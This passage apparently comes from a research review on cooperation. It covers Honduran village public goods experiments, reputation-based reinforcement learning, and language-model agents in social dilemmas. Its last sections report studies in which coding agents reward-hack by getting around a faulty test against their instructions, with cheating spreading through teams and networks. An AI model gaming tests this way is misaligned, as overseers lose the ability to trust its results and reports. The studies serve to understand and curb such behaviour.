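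"Durable" is too strong for many of these players, however, because 43% crossed the 6-lempira line at least twice between the first round and the last. A statistical model in the main text estimates the chance of leaving either path at under 3% per round, but a version of it in the appendix estimates 17% to 24%, and the raw figure is about 19%.

It is also unclear whether players fall into two distinct types. An algorithm that grouped similar histories did better with two clusters than with three or more, but the measure used can't compare two clusters with a single continuous range. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random resamples of the villages, the low cluster's share of players often varied between 30% and 65%.

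Based on how they responded to their groupmates, 48% of players were conditional cooperators, close to the share in Zurich, and 8.5% were free riders. Another 3% gave more up to a point and then less, and 40% fitted none of these patterns.

### A model that splits for the wrong reason

Papamichalis and colleagues explain the two paths with a model of what players want. Leaving out what the others give in the current round, which a player can't change, someone who contributes $c$ gets

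$$-0.6\,c + d\sqrt{c} - h\,e^{-k(c-m)^2},$$

where $m$ is what the groupmates gave on average in the previous round. The first term is the net cost of giving and the second is the pleasure of giving. On their own, these two terms make $c^*=(d/1.2)^2$ the best contribution. With the median estimate of $d=2.8$ that is 5.4 lempiras.

The last term is at its lowest when $c=m$, so it represents a dislike of giving the same as one's groupmates. A population that has settled at $c^*$ can split into high and low contributors if this dislike is strong enough, namely if

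$$2kh > \frac{d}{4\,(c^*)^{3/2}}.$$

For the median player, the right-hand side is 0.055. But the estimates of $2kh$ are close to zero for most players, and zero for everyone in two variants of the model, so the model predicts little or no splitting. If players wanted to match their groupmates instead, the exponent would have the opposite sign and the population would never split. The model therefore can't explain how peer influence would create two paths.

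### Is 60% a tipping point?

Papamichalis and colleagues report two thresholds, the first a "tipping point" at 5.75 lempiras. Players who had given less than this tended to raise their contribution in the next round, and those who had given more tended to lower it. People would move away from a real tipping point on both sides. The reported movement toward 5.75 lempiras is what one would expect if unusually high or low contributions are often followed by more typical ones.

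The more important threshold is for whole villages, which had an even chance of ending with high contributions if about 60% of their players contributed more than 5.75 lempiras at the start (95% confidence interval 55% to 64%). Papamichalis and colleagues suggest that programmes should encourage early contributions until a village passes this threshold, after which cooperation should be more likely to sustain itself.

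But players saw results only from their own group of five, so they couldn't have responded to the share of high contributors in the village. The 60% figure also follows from the table above without any tipping. Suppose players move between high and low at the rates in the table, whatever anyone else does. If a share $s$ of a village starts high, the share that finishes high will on average be

$$0.69\,s + 0.18\,(1-s),$$

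which reaches one half at $s=62\%$. The chance of a high finish would still rise steeply around that point. In a village with 19 players, about the average, the chance that most of them finish high goes from 12% if 40% start high to 81% if 80% do.

The early share therefore helps predict how a village will finish, but it doesn't show that getting a few more people to contribute early would change what the others do. The average village was already close to the threshold, with 59% of all players starting with high contributions, and contributions still fell.

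### How strongly did groupmates influence each other?

Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that when groupmates' average contribution rose by one lempira, a player gave about one lempira more in the next round. The claim that influence keeps groups on their paths rests on this estimate.

The Honduran players' one-for-one response to their groupmates' average is somewhat larger than the laboratory effect. Fowler and Christakis found that a player gave 0.19 units more for each extra unit from one groupmate. If the average of three groupmates rises by one unit, the player therefore gives $3\times0.19=0.57$ units more. The Honduran players had four groupmates, so their response works out to 0.25 lempiras for each extra lempira from one groupmate.

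It is hard to show that the groupmates caused the change. Economists often use an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, if a coin toss made some people's groupmates more generous, economists could estimate the groupmates' influence by dividing the resulting change in those people's own giving by the change in their groupmates' giving.

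The instrument was what the same groupmates had given one round earlier still. That predicts their later giving very well, but it is far from random. The player had already seen the result of that earlier round and may still have been reacting to it. The player's own contributions may also have influenced what the groupmates gave. If a whole group's giving drifts slowly up or down for any reason, the two changes in the division will be about equal, so the estimate will be close to one even if nobody responds to the previous round.

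Other methods applied to the same data give very different answers:

| Method | Effect of one lempira more from the average groupmate | Effect per groupmate |
|---|---|---|
| **Groupmates' earlier giving as instrument** | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| **Comparing each player with their own average** | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| **Model with players' and villages' characteristics** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Group make-up and trends in other villages as instrument** | −0.14 to 0.90 | −0.04 to 0.23 |
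| **Laboratory, for comparison** | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The fourth row gives a 95% confidence interval because that instrument is too weak for a precise estimate. The estimate in the second row matches the laboratory figure exactly, but it fails a simple check. Papamichalis and colleagues added groupmates' contributions from the current round, which players couldn't yet see, and found that these also predicted players' own contributions, at 0.18 lempiras for each lempira. They accept in their appendix that this favours reading the peer effects as associations.

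The random assignment to groups allows a better test. Men gave 0.57 lempiras more per round than women, so players assigned to groups with more men should have had more generous groupmates. If influence were strong, those players would have given more as well. With groupmates' sex, religion and indigenous identity as instruments, the estimated effect of their giving was near zero. Papamichalis and colleagues take this to mean only that players don't respond to contributions in the same round. But each group kept the same members, so groupmates who were more generous because of these traits in one round would usually have been more generous in the previous round too. The result therefore also counts against a strong delayed effect, although differences between men and women are a fairly imprecise way to measure it.

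The variation in contributions is also evidence against one-for-one matching, which should have made members of the same group more alike and groups more different from each other. Differences between individual players accounted for 62% of the variation, differences between villages for 3% and differences between groups for none, so members of the same group were no more alike than members of different groups in the same village. Among the Hadza, by contrast, differences between camps accounted for at least 24% of the variation in giving.

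The lasting differences in cooperation in Honduras seem to be mainly between individuals. Players were assigned to groups at random, so these differences can't come from cooperators choosing each other, and there is little sign that groupmates created them. The laboratory evidence still makes a modest influence between groupmates likely.

### Friends, central people and seeding

Before the games, the researchers asked villagers to name their friends. Players who named more friends gave slightly more, about 0.03 lempiras per round for each friend. The average player named seven, which corresponds to giving about 0.2 lempiras more per round than someone who named none. The game can't have caused these friendships, but sociable people may differ from others in ways that also make them generous. Players were anonymous, so their friends had little opportunity to reward or punish them.

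Papamichalis and colleagues conclude from such results in their abstract that early, high contributions by socially central people steer groups onto the high path. Their experiment didn't test this, because it randomised who played together but not who contributed early or how much. Well-connected people give a little more themselves, but this doesn't show that others follow them, particularly when the others can't tell who they are. The existing data could partly test the claim by checking whether groups that by chance received a larger number of well-connected members went on to give more.

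A proper test would assign the "seeds", the people whom researchers get to act first. Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis did this for health practices in 176 Honduran villages in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments in isolated villages* (2024). The cooperation experiment later drew its 134 villages from the same cohort. The trial varied the share of households that received health education, from none to all, and how researchers picked them. In some villages they chose households at random. In others they chose random villagers and then recruited a friend of each, which tends to reach better-connected people because those with many friends are more likely to be somebody's friend. With friends as seeds, fewer households had to receive the education for a village to reach a given level of uptake.

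Papamichalis and colleagues recommend a similar design for cooperation, with randomised seeding in mapped networks. Its success with health practices doesn't guarantee that it would work for cooperation, because copying a generous neighbour in a public goods game loses money, while copying a neighbour's health practice usually benefits the family that does it.

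## Reputation and empathy among artificial agents

In experiments with computer programs, researchers can decide what each agent knows, whom it meets and how it learns. Villagers, by contrast, bring friendships and habits that researchers can't assign at random. Some programs use reinforcement learning, trying actions and more often repeating those that bring more reward. Others are large language models, which receive a description of the game and output a move.

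### Why programs that learn from reward defect

In the donation game, a program that learns from its own reward cooperates less over time, because cooperating reduces that reward by $c$ whatever its partner does. Programs that learn independently therefore tend to end in mutual defection, as populations do when people copy successful people.

Reputation and partner selection can change this by making future help depend on present behaviour. If cooperating now raises the chance of receiving help later by $r$, the program learns to cooperate when $rb>c$, the same condition as in the evolutionary models. But $r$ depends on what the other programs have learned. At first none of them responds to reputations, so $r$ is zero, and they may all learn to defect before reputations start to affect who receives help.

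In 2020 Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi showed that cooperation could emerge among learning programs that select their partners. In 2021 Kevin McKee and colleagues used learning agents to model human groups that cooperated when members could recognise each other but not when they were anonymous. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Anastassacos and others in which learners who saw public reputations started cooperating only when some agents had fixed strategies or there was an extra reward.

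### Rewards that depend on reputation

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build reputation into the reward. Their method, LR2, gives each agent two small neural networks. One decides whether to cooperate, based on the reputations of the agent and its neighbours. The other rates each neighbour after every round. An agent's reputation $P$ is a running average of the ratings it receives, from 0 to 1, and the agent learns from

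$$\text{reward} = [\beta+(1-\beta)P]\times\text{payoff},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the payoff that counts whatever the agent's reputation.

Each agent learns to give ratings that change its neighbours' behaviour to its own advantage, without being told that cooperation deserves a good rating. It receives a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' ratings, and a mild penalty produced the most cooperation.

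Ren and colleagues put 400 agents on a grid, where each played with four neighbours. Two agents each received a payoff of 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after training, alongside the rates for two comparison groups, one that saw only past actions and one that saw reputations but learned from its ordinary payoffs.

| Game | Payoff for exploiting / being exploited | Past actions only | Reputations visible | LR2 |
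|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, weak** | 1.1 / −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, stronger** | 1.3 / −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| **Snowdrift game** | 1.3 / 0.3 | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| **Stag hunt** | 0.7 / −0.3 | 28% | 99% | 100% |

The change in rewards explains much of LR2's success in the stronger dilemma. With $\beta=0.5$, exploiting a cooperator counts as only 0.65 for an agent with no reputation, while mutual cooperation counts as 1 for an agent with a perfect one. Cooperating is then the best response to a cooperator, though defecting is still the best response to a defector. LR2 has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which is much easier to solve. Designers can achieve this if they control every agent's training, but the result does not show that selfish learners would learn to cooperate unaided.

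Cooperators also formed clusters on the grid. Agents couldn't move or choose their neighbours, so these clusters must have come from influence.

### Learning whom to trust and how to act together

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that LR2's reward can backfire. In the donation game, a donor's only immediate payoff is a loss, and a better reputation makes that loss larger. With $c=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, an agent with a perfect reputation loses 0.1 by helping, while an agent with no reputation loses only 0.05. On Ren and colleagues' grid, agents give and receive at the same time, so a better reputation usually makes a gain larger.

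Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, leaves the payoffs alone. Each agent has a private opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and does the following in each round:

1. It combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network.
2. It decides whether to cooperate with its current partner, given its opinion of that partner.
3. It revises this opinion on the basis of their last two encounters.

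Training adjusts all three steps together to increase the agent's payoffs. The agent therefore learns to form whatever opinions lead to profitable decisions, with some pressure to agree with its neighbours.

In one test, Song and colleagues placed a single COOPER agent among nine programmed agents that defected unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5. The COOPER agent cooperated until its reputation passed 0.5. Its good opinion of the agents that then cooperated spread through the network, and those agents began cooperating with each other. When ten COOPER agents learned from scratch, they cooperated more than agents using LR2 or PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The PPO agents ended up defecting. COOPER agents cooperated less without gossip, and not at all without the third step.

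But the rules the agents learned were generally the opposite of what the leading eight prescribe. When everyone was connected, agents tended to defect against partners with whom they had just cooperated and cooperate with those against whom they had just defected. In a sparser network, agents with few ties always cooperated, except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. If these agents followed the same rule with a partner who always defected, they would cooperate every time. Song and colleagues see the rules as flexible adaptations to the network, but this cooperation may depend on the absence of agents that always defect.

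### Calculating the value of a good name

A learner may fail to cooperate even where reputation already works, because the reward for a good deed arrives late and through other agents. Lin and colleagues designed the reciprocity gradient to deal with this delay. Their learner first observes how others treat agents with different reputations and what they report about each other's actions. It fits a small neural network to each agent's behaviour, which gives it a simulated population. There it can calculate how a slightly larger donation $a$ would change the report $\sigma$ about it, then its reputation $s$, and then a later partner's donation $a'$:

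$$\frac{da'}{da}=\frac{\partial a'}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial\sigma}\cdot\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial a}.$$

The sum of this over later partners is the $r$ in $rb>c$. The learner calculates $r$ from its model of the others rather than discovering it by trial and error. It also calculates how its own reports about others would eventually affect its payoff.

In the main test, the learner met two programmed agents. One always defected, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner therefore had to keep a good reputation and help the cooperative agent keep one too. The learner reached 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation, whereas LR2 and another standard algorithm, TD3, learned to give almost nothing. When each pair could meet only once in each role, the learner reached 79% and no longer distinguished good behaviour from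 bad in its reports.

Ren and colleagues designed LR2 for populations in which every agent learns that way, so its failure here doesn't contradict their results. Lin and colleagues tested a single learner among agents whose responses to reputation were already fixed. Their method shows how a newcomer can fit into a working reputation system, but not how such a system could arise. In a prisoner's dilemma against two followers of stern judging, the learner exploited even partners in good standing when that earned it a higher reward.

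### Language models that gossip

Language models can learn what a reputation is from the many examples in their training text, so they don't have to learn it by playing a game. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had language models play a donation game in which no pair met twice. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. After each encounter, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism.

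Agents alternated between giving and receiving. If a payoff in the next round is worth $\gamma$ times as much as one now, a donor who always cooperates among cooperators can expect

$$(\gamma b-c)(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots).$$

If everyone refuses to help a donor who has defected, that donor gets nothing more. Cooperation can therefore be stable if $\gamma\ge c/b$ and the game has no known end. Universal defection is also stable, so theory alone doesn't predict what the models will do.

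Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with $\gamma=0.99$ and no announced end:

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
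| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the three lowest rates with gossip varied widely between runs. Zhu and colleagues class the first four as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. With gossip, the two groups cooperated about equally, at 87% and 85% on average. But if the agents knew when the game would end, which removed the incentive to cooperate, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models continued to cooperate.

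Gossip also gave some protection against cheats. Agents helped a persistent defector less as it met more of them. With most models, two attackers that defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else still earned less than the other agents.

Wording mattered more than the classic models would predict. Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had not agreed on what the digits meant. Even when they had, several models still did worse than with full messages. A written message can explain why an action was wrong, which may help the agents settle on a shared standard.

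Because everyone reads the same messages, this gossip works like the common source in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model and avoids most disagreement.

### Why reputation did worse than repetition

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found reputation much less effective. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

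| Conditions | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **One round, no further help** | 0.07 |
| **New partners, with their records and their past partners' records** | 0.23 |
| **New partners, with their own records only** | 0.32 |
| **Same partner every round** | 0.59 |
| **A mediator to whom players can hand over their decision** | 0.70 |
| **Contracts with payments between players** | 0.80 |

All these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in theory. In the repeated games, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and players saw up to three past rounds, which was enough to make cooperation rational.

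In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the Gemini models chose the selfish option 50% to 100% of the time. They then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The models' explanations of their decisions included uncertainty about the other players 58% of the time, but not reciprocity.

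These habits probably do more damage when partners change, because retaliation then also damages the retaliator's record, as under image scoring, and not just the current pair. Cooperation was slightly lower when the models had information about past partners, although this information should help by showing which defections were justified. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly, and cooperation under reputation did improve with a shorter record. It also improved when further rounds became less likely, which should have weakened the incentive to cooperate, so the models were evidently not just calculating the value of a good reputation.

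Several differences could explain why Zhu and colleagues got so much more cooperation than Tewolde and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues' agents read explicit judgments, while Tewolde and colleagues' agents had to interpret bare records. Cooperation dropped when Zhu and colleagues used single digits, which suggests that the form of the information matters. CoopEval also mixed stronger and weaker models in the same population, included harder games and made future rounds less certain. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

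CoopEval may also understate how well repetition would work in the long run. When Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful models become more common, the score for repetition rose to 0.99. They could not run the same calculation for reputation.

### How models treat reputations and judge others

Smaller models respond to a stranger's reputation. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones, compared with 37 points for the two instruction-tuned models. Telling the models that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the instruction-tuned models. When their choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes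 defected more against partners with the highest possible score than against those one point below, perhaps because a very trustworthy partner looked easy to exploit.

Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, became better at telling generous partners from exploitative ones in repeated games when it was reminded that the best move in one round might not bring the highest total score. The gap between its cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model. *SODE* describes the reminder in its conclusion as being about future reputations, but the wording mentions only the total score.

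Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which players in their three-player public goods game deserved a good reputation, running each situation 50 times. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing almost regardless of the other players' reputations, much like image scoring. Wei and colleagues then gave the models guidance, either the common features of the leading eight or the aim of sustaining cooperation while resisting free riders. The models became more willing to approve of refusing bad players, especially when both other players were bad. But they usually still condemned a good player for refusing when only one was bad, although the rule "one bad, halt" requires that refusal.

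Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving" towards agents who help defectors. The models are harsh towards agents who refuse to help defectors, which gives agents a reason to keep helping them. How serious this fault is depends on whether people share the same opinions of one another. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of private opinions, rules that let good people help bad ones kept more of their followers in good standing.

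### Concern for others and reading their faces

Some learning agents have something like emotional empathy built in, because their rewards include the payoffs of others. In LASE, which Fanqi Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, an agent gives part of its reward to other agents, and gives more to those that seem friendly. It estimates another agent's friendliness by comparing how much that agent's action helped it with how much other actions that agent might have taken would have helped. It predicts those alternatives by considering the situation from the other agent's position.

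Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation to set the degree of concern. Their 10,000 agents sit on a grid and play with four neighbours. Helping a neighbour costs $c$ and gives the neighbour $1+c$. If $R$ is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, from 0 to 1, the agent learns from

$$(1-R)\times\text{own payoff}+R\times\text{neighbours' average payoff}.$$

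Payoffs are averages over four games, so cooperating costs an agent $c$ and raises its neighbours' average payoff by $(1+c)/4$. Leaving later rounds aside, it pays if

$$R > \frac{4c}{1+5c}.$$

Everyone cooperated in the simulations as long as the cost $c$ was at most 0.42. At that cost, the formula requires $R$ to exceed 0.54. At higher costs cooperation collapsed abruptly, and around 0.47 the outcome depended on the starting conditions. Reputations started at 0.5 on average, so for $c$ below one third cooperation was already advantageous in a typical neighbourhood before anyone had earned a reputation. The model therefore assumes much of the concern for others that makes cooperation possible.

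*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether language models respond to emotion. Models played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed partners. The models first learned whether their partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner then followed a generous or an exploitative strategy, and a picture of its face appeared after each round. Cooperative faces showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, while competitive faces showed the reverse.

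Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o responded to all three signals. Averaged across these models and earlier human participants, players cooperated 54.6% of the time with partners who showed cooperative emotions and 43.6% with those who showed competitive ones. Reputation had a larger effect, as players cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 33.4% with those who had a bad one.

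The newer Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied mainly on what the partner did. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones. Reputation still affected how often they cooperated (61.9% against 41.5%). The partner's emotional expression had no significant effect overall, and only Gemini 3 responded to it significantly. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and sometimes on the partner's expression.

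De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models use faces mainly when other signals conflict. However, the two generations are not strictly comparable, because the newer models had to explain every decision. The researchers did not ask the older models for explanations in the main experiment, since asking can change behaviour.

None of this work tests whether artificial agents judge a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient, as in Radzvilavicius and colleagues' model. LASE considers another agent's position to predict what it might do, not to decide whether a refusal was justified. The faces in de Melo and colleagues' experiment help a model predict how its own partner will act. In Zhu and colleagues' game, a recipient with a bad reputation could realise that a donor had refused because of earlier gossip, but the main analysis doesn't show whether recipients excused such refusals,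 because it compares messages about cooperation with messages about defection. Wei and colleagues used models as outside judges, but in a game where everyone agreed about reputations, so the donor's view always matched the judge's. The test suggested earlier for people, in which donor and observer see different records, would work for models too.

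## The spread of cooperation and cheating among language-model agents

Language-model agents that work together can influence each other even when no one tracks reputations, because they see what the others did and read their messages. Some researchers hope to use such agents in place of people in social experiments, so it matters whether the agents influence each other in the same way people do.

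### The same average from different rules

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an earlier human experiment with language-model agents. Players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours, either on a lattice with four neighbours each or on an uneven network with between 2 and 16. In a control version, the neighbours changed every round. The researchers first tried nine models on the lattice and found very different levels of cooperation. They continued with Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one, so some of the agreement with human results comes from that choice.

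| Network | People: average cooperation | Agents: average cooperation | People: standard deviation | Agents: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lattice, fixed** | 37% | 29% | 17 points | 7 points |
| **Uneven, fixed** | 41% | 31% | 16 points | 15 points |
| **Lattice, changing neighbours** | 29% | 24% | 21 points | 5 points |
| **Uneven, changing neighbours** | 32% | 36% | 21 points | 9 points |

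Cooperation among the agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it had among people. But the agents differed less from each other than people did, and they responded differently to their neighbours. On the fixed lattice, an agent's chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed by an average of 39 percentage points from that of people whose neighbours had behaved in the same way. Agents that had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced some of these differences but did not remove them.

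A simple calculation shows how a similar average can hide a different rule. Suppose everyone cooperates with probability $a+sx$, where $x$ is the share of the population that cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation then settles at $x=a/(1-s)$. The three rules below all lead to 30%. Now replace a tenth of each population with agents that always cooperate:

| Rule | Cooperation before | Cooperation among the rest afterwards |
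|---|---|---|
| **Ignore others: $0.30$** | 30% | 30% |
| **Follow others: $0.06+0.8x$** | 30% | 50% |
| **Do the opposite: $0.54-0.8x$** | 30% | 27% |

Agents that follow the wrong rule could therefore reproduce the results of a past experiment and still give misleading predictions about, for example, a programme that recruits a few generous villagers to go first.

### Network shape and central agents

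In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), 50 agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours. The agents ran on a small model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, and each had a prompt describing one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Over 20 rounds, cooperation averaged 48% on a regular network where each agent had four neighbours, 46% on a network with a few random long-distance ties, and 37% on one with many.

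Qiu's explanation is that tight clusters protect cooperators and long-distance ties expose them to exploitation. The networks' measurements don't support this, because the regular network had much less clustering than the network with a few long-distance ties (0.09 compared with 0.34), and its agents were fewer steps apart on average. Either something else helped the regular network, or the small difference between the two networks' results may be due to chance.

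In a network with a few highly connected hubs, cooperation was 67.5% when the hubs, the best-connected tenth of agents, had a sociable, caring personality and 28% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the five hubs probably take part in about half of all ties, so changing their behaviour changes the average even if no other agent follows them. Better evidence is that cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when Qiu stopped telling agents how their neighbours had behaved.

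### Agents that hardly adapt to risk

A group can also look cooperative because each agent follows a fixed habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave less than 120 in total, everyone lost their remaining units with probability $p$. When $p$ is 10%, players who all give nothing can expect to keep 36 units each, while players who split the target equally keep only 20, so they do better by not reaching it.

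Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when the risk was zero. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more, but they kept contributing as before.

The agents responded to each other. When Huynh and colleagues gave a model five programmed partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models gave, while risk explained almost none. Some responses were the reverse of conditional cooperation. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when its five partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which gave far more than necessary. Suri and Watts suspected that people with several generous neighbours are also tempted to give less.

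One agent can also make a group fail without influencing the others. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target at the risk levels that Huynh and colleagues compared, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually gave nothing in the last round, when it was too late for the others to make up the difference.

Huynh and colleagues then used the pairwise comparison rule to calculate which models would spread if agents copied others with higher payoffs. Within a group, whoever gives less earns more, unless everyone loses everything. In a population of six, copying therefore favoured Qwen, which gave less than its partners. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. In a population of 30, agents could also copy members of more successful groups, and at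 moderate and high risk this favoured Gemini, which tended to give an equal share.

### From one cheat to many

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which an agent exploits a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

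When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

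In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. This comparison alone doesn't prove influence. Teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempted one agent could have tempted the next, like Joey and Ian on the collapsing bridge. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
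|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| **One** | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| **Three** | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is clearly causal, and very large for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating passes between coding agents. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that paper's tests, so models may rank differently in other settings.

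### What rejecting the cheat changed

Rejection reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still cheated, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

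Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. Acceptance may act as permission, and the record also shows agents a method that works. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method in the record, which would explain why rejection protected only partially. Lone agents also cheated more after seeing a working cheat with no author (12 of 60, compared with 4 of 60), and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. Some of what looks like social influence may therefore be agents learning how to cheat. Deleting rejected cheats from the record would be a good test of this, and Vaid recommends it.

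To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents that weren't planted all ran on the same model, and they could not choose partners because the experimenter assigned their neighbours.

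The spread depended heavily on the task, however. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Do honesty and cooperation spread as strongly?

Honest examples did not prevent cheating in Vaid's experiments. When agents saw six teammates whose honest code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Warnings in the team chat worked much better. Among agents that saw a cheat without a label, 61 of 80 cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning and 2 when two did. But the warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat. When the cheat was already labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.

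Persuasion can spread cooperation too. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two teams of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, and each team discussed its move before voting. Adding one agent trained to argue for cooperation raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When that agent could announce its vote but not argue, the rate was only 38%.

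Hsing and colleagues also trained an agent to argue for defection, and it cut cooperation among LLaMA agents from 62% to 13%. A LLaMA agent trained to argue for cooperation raised it from 63% to 97%. Defection had no clear advantage in this experiment. The fall was larger in percentage points, but cooperation had less room to rise. The cooperative agent closed about nine tenths of the gap to full cooperation, while the other agent removed about four fifths of the initial cooperation.

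Cooperation spread poorly when agents met only in pairs. In a simulated economy, trades between an agent trained to cooperate and an ordinary agent succeeded about 80% of the time. Trades between two ordinary agents succeeded 35% of the time when no agents were trained, 30% when two fifths of the population was trained and 38% when half was. Ordinary agents treated cooperators well but seldom passed the behaviour on, which they would have to do for cooperation to cascade. Late in the simulation, however, ordinary agents had a higher success rate when half the population was trained (55%, compared with 18% without trained agents).

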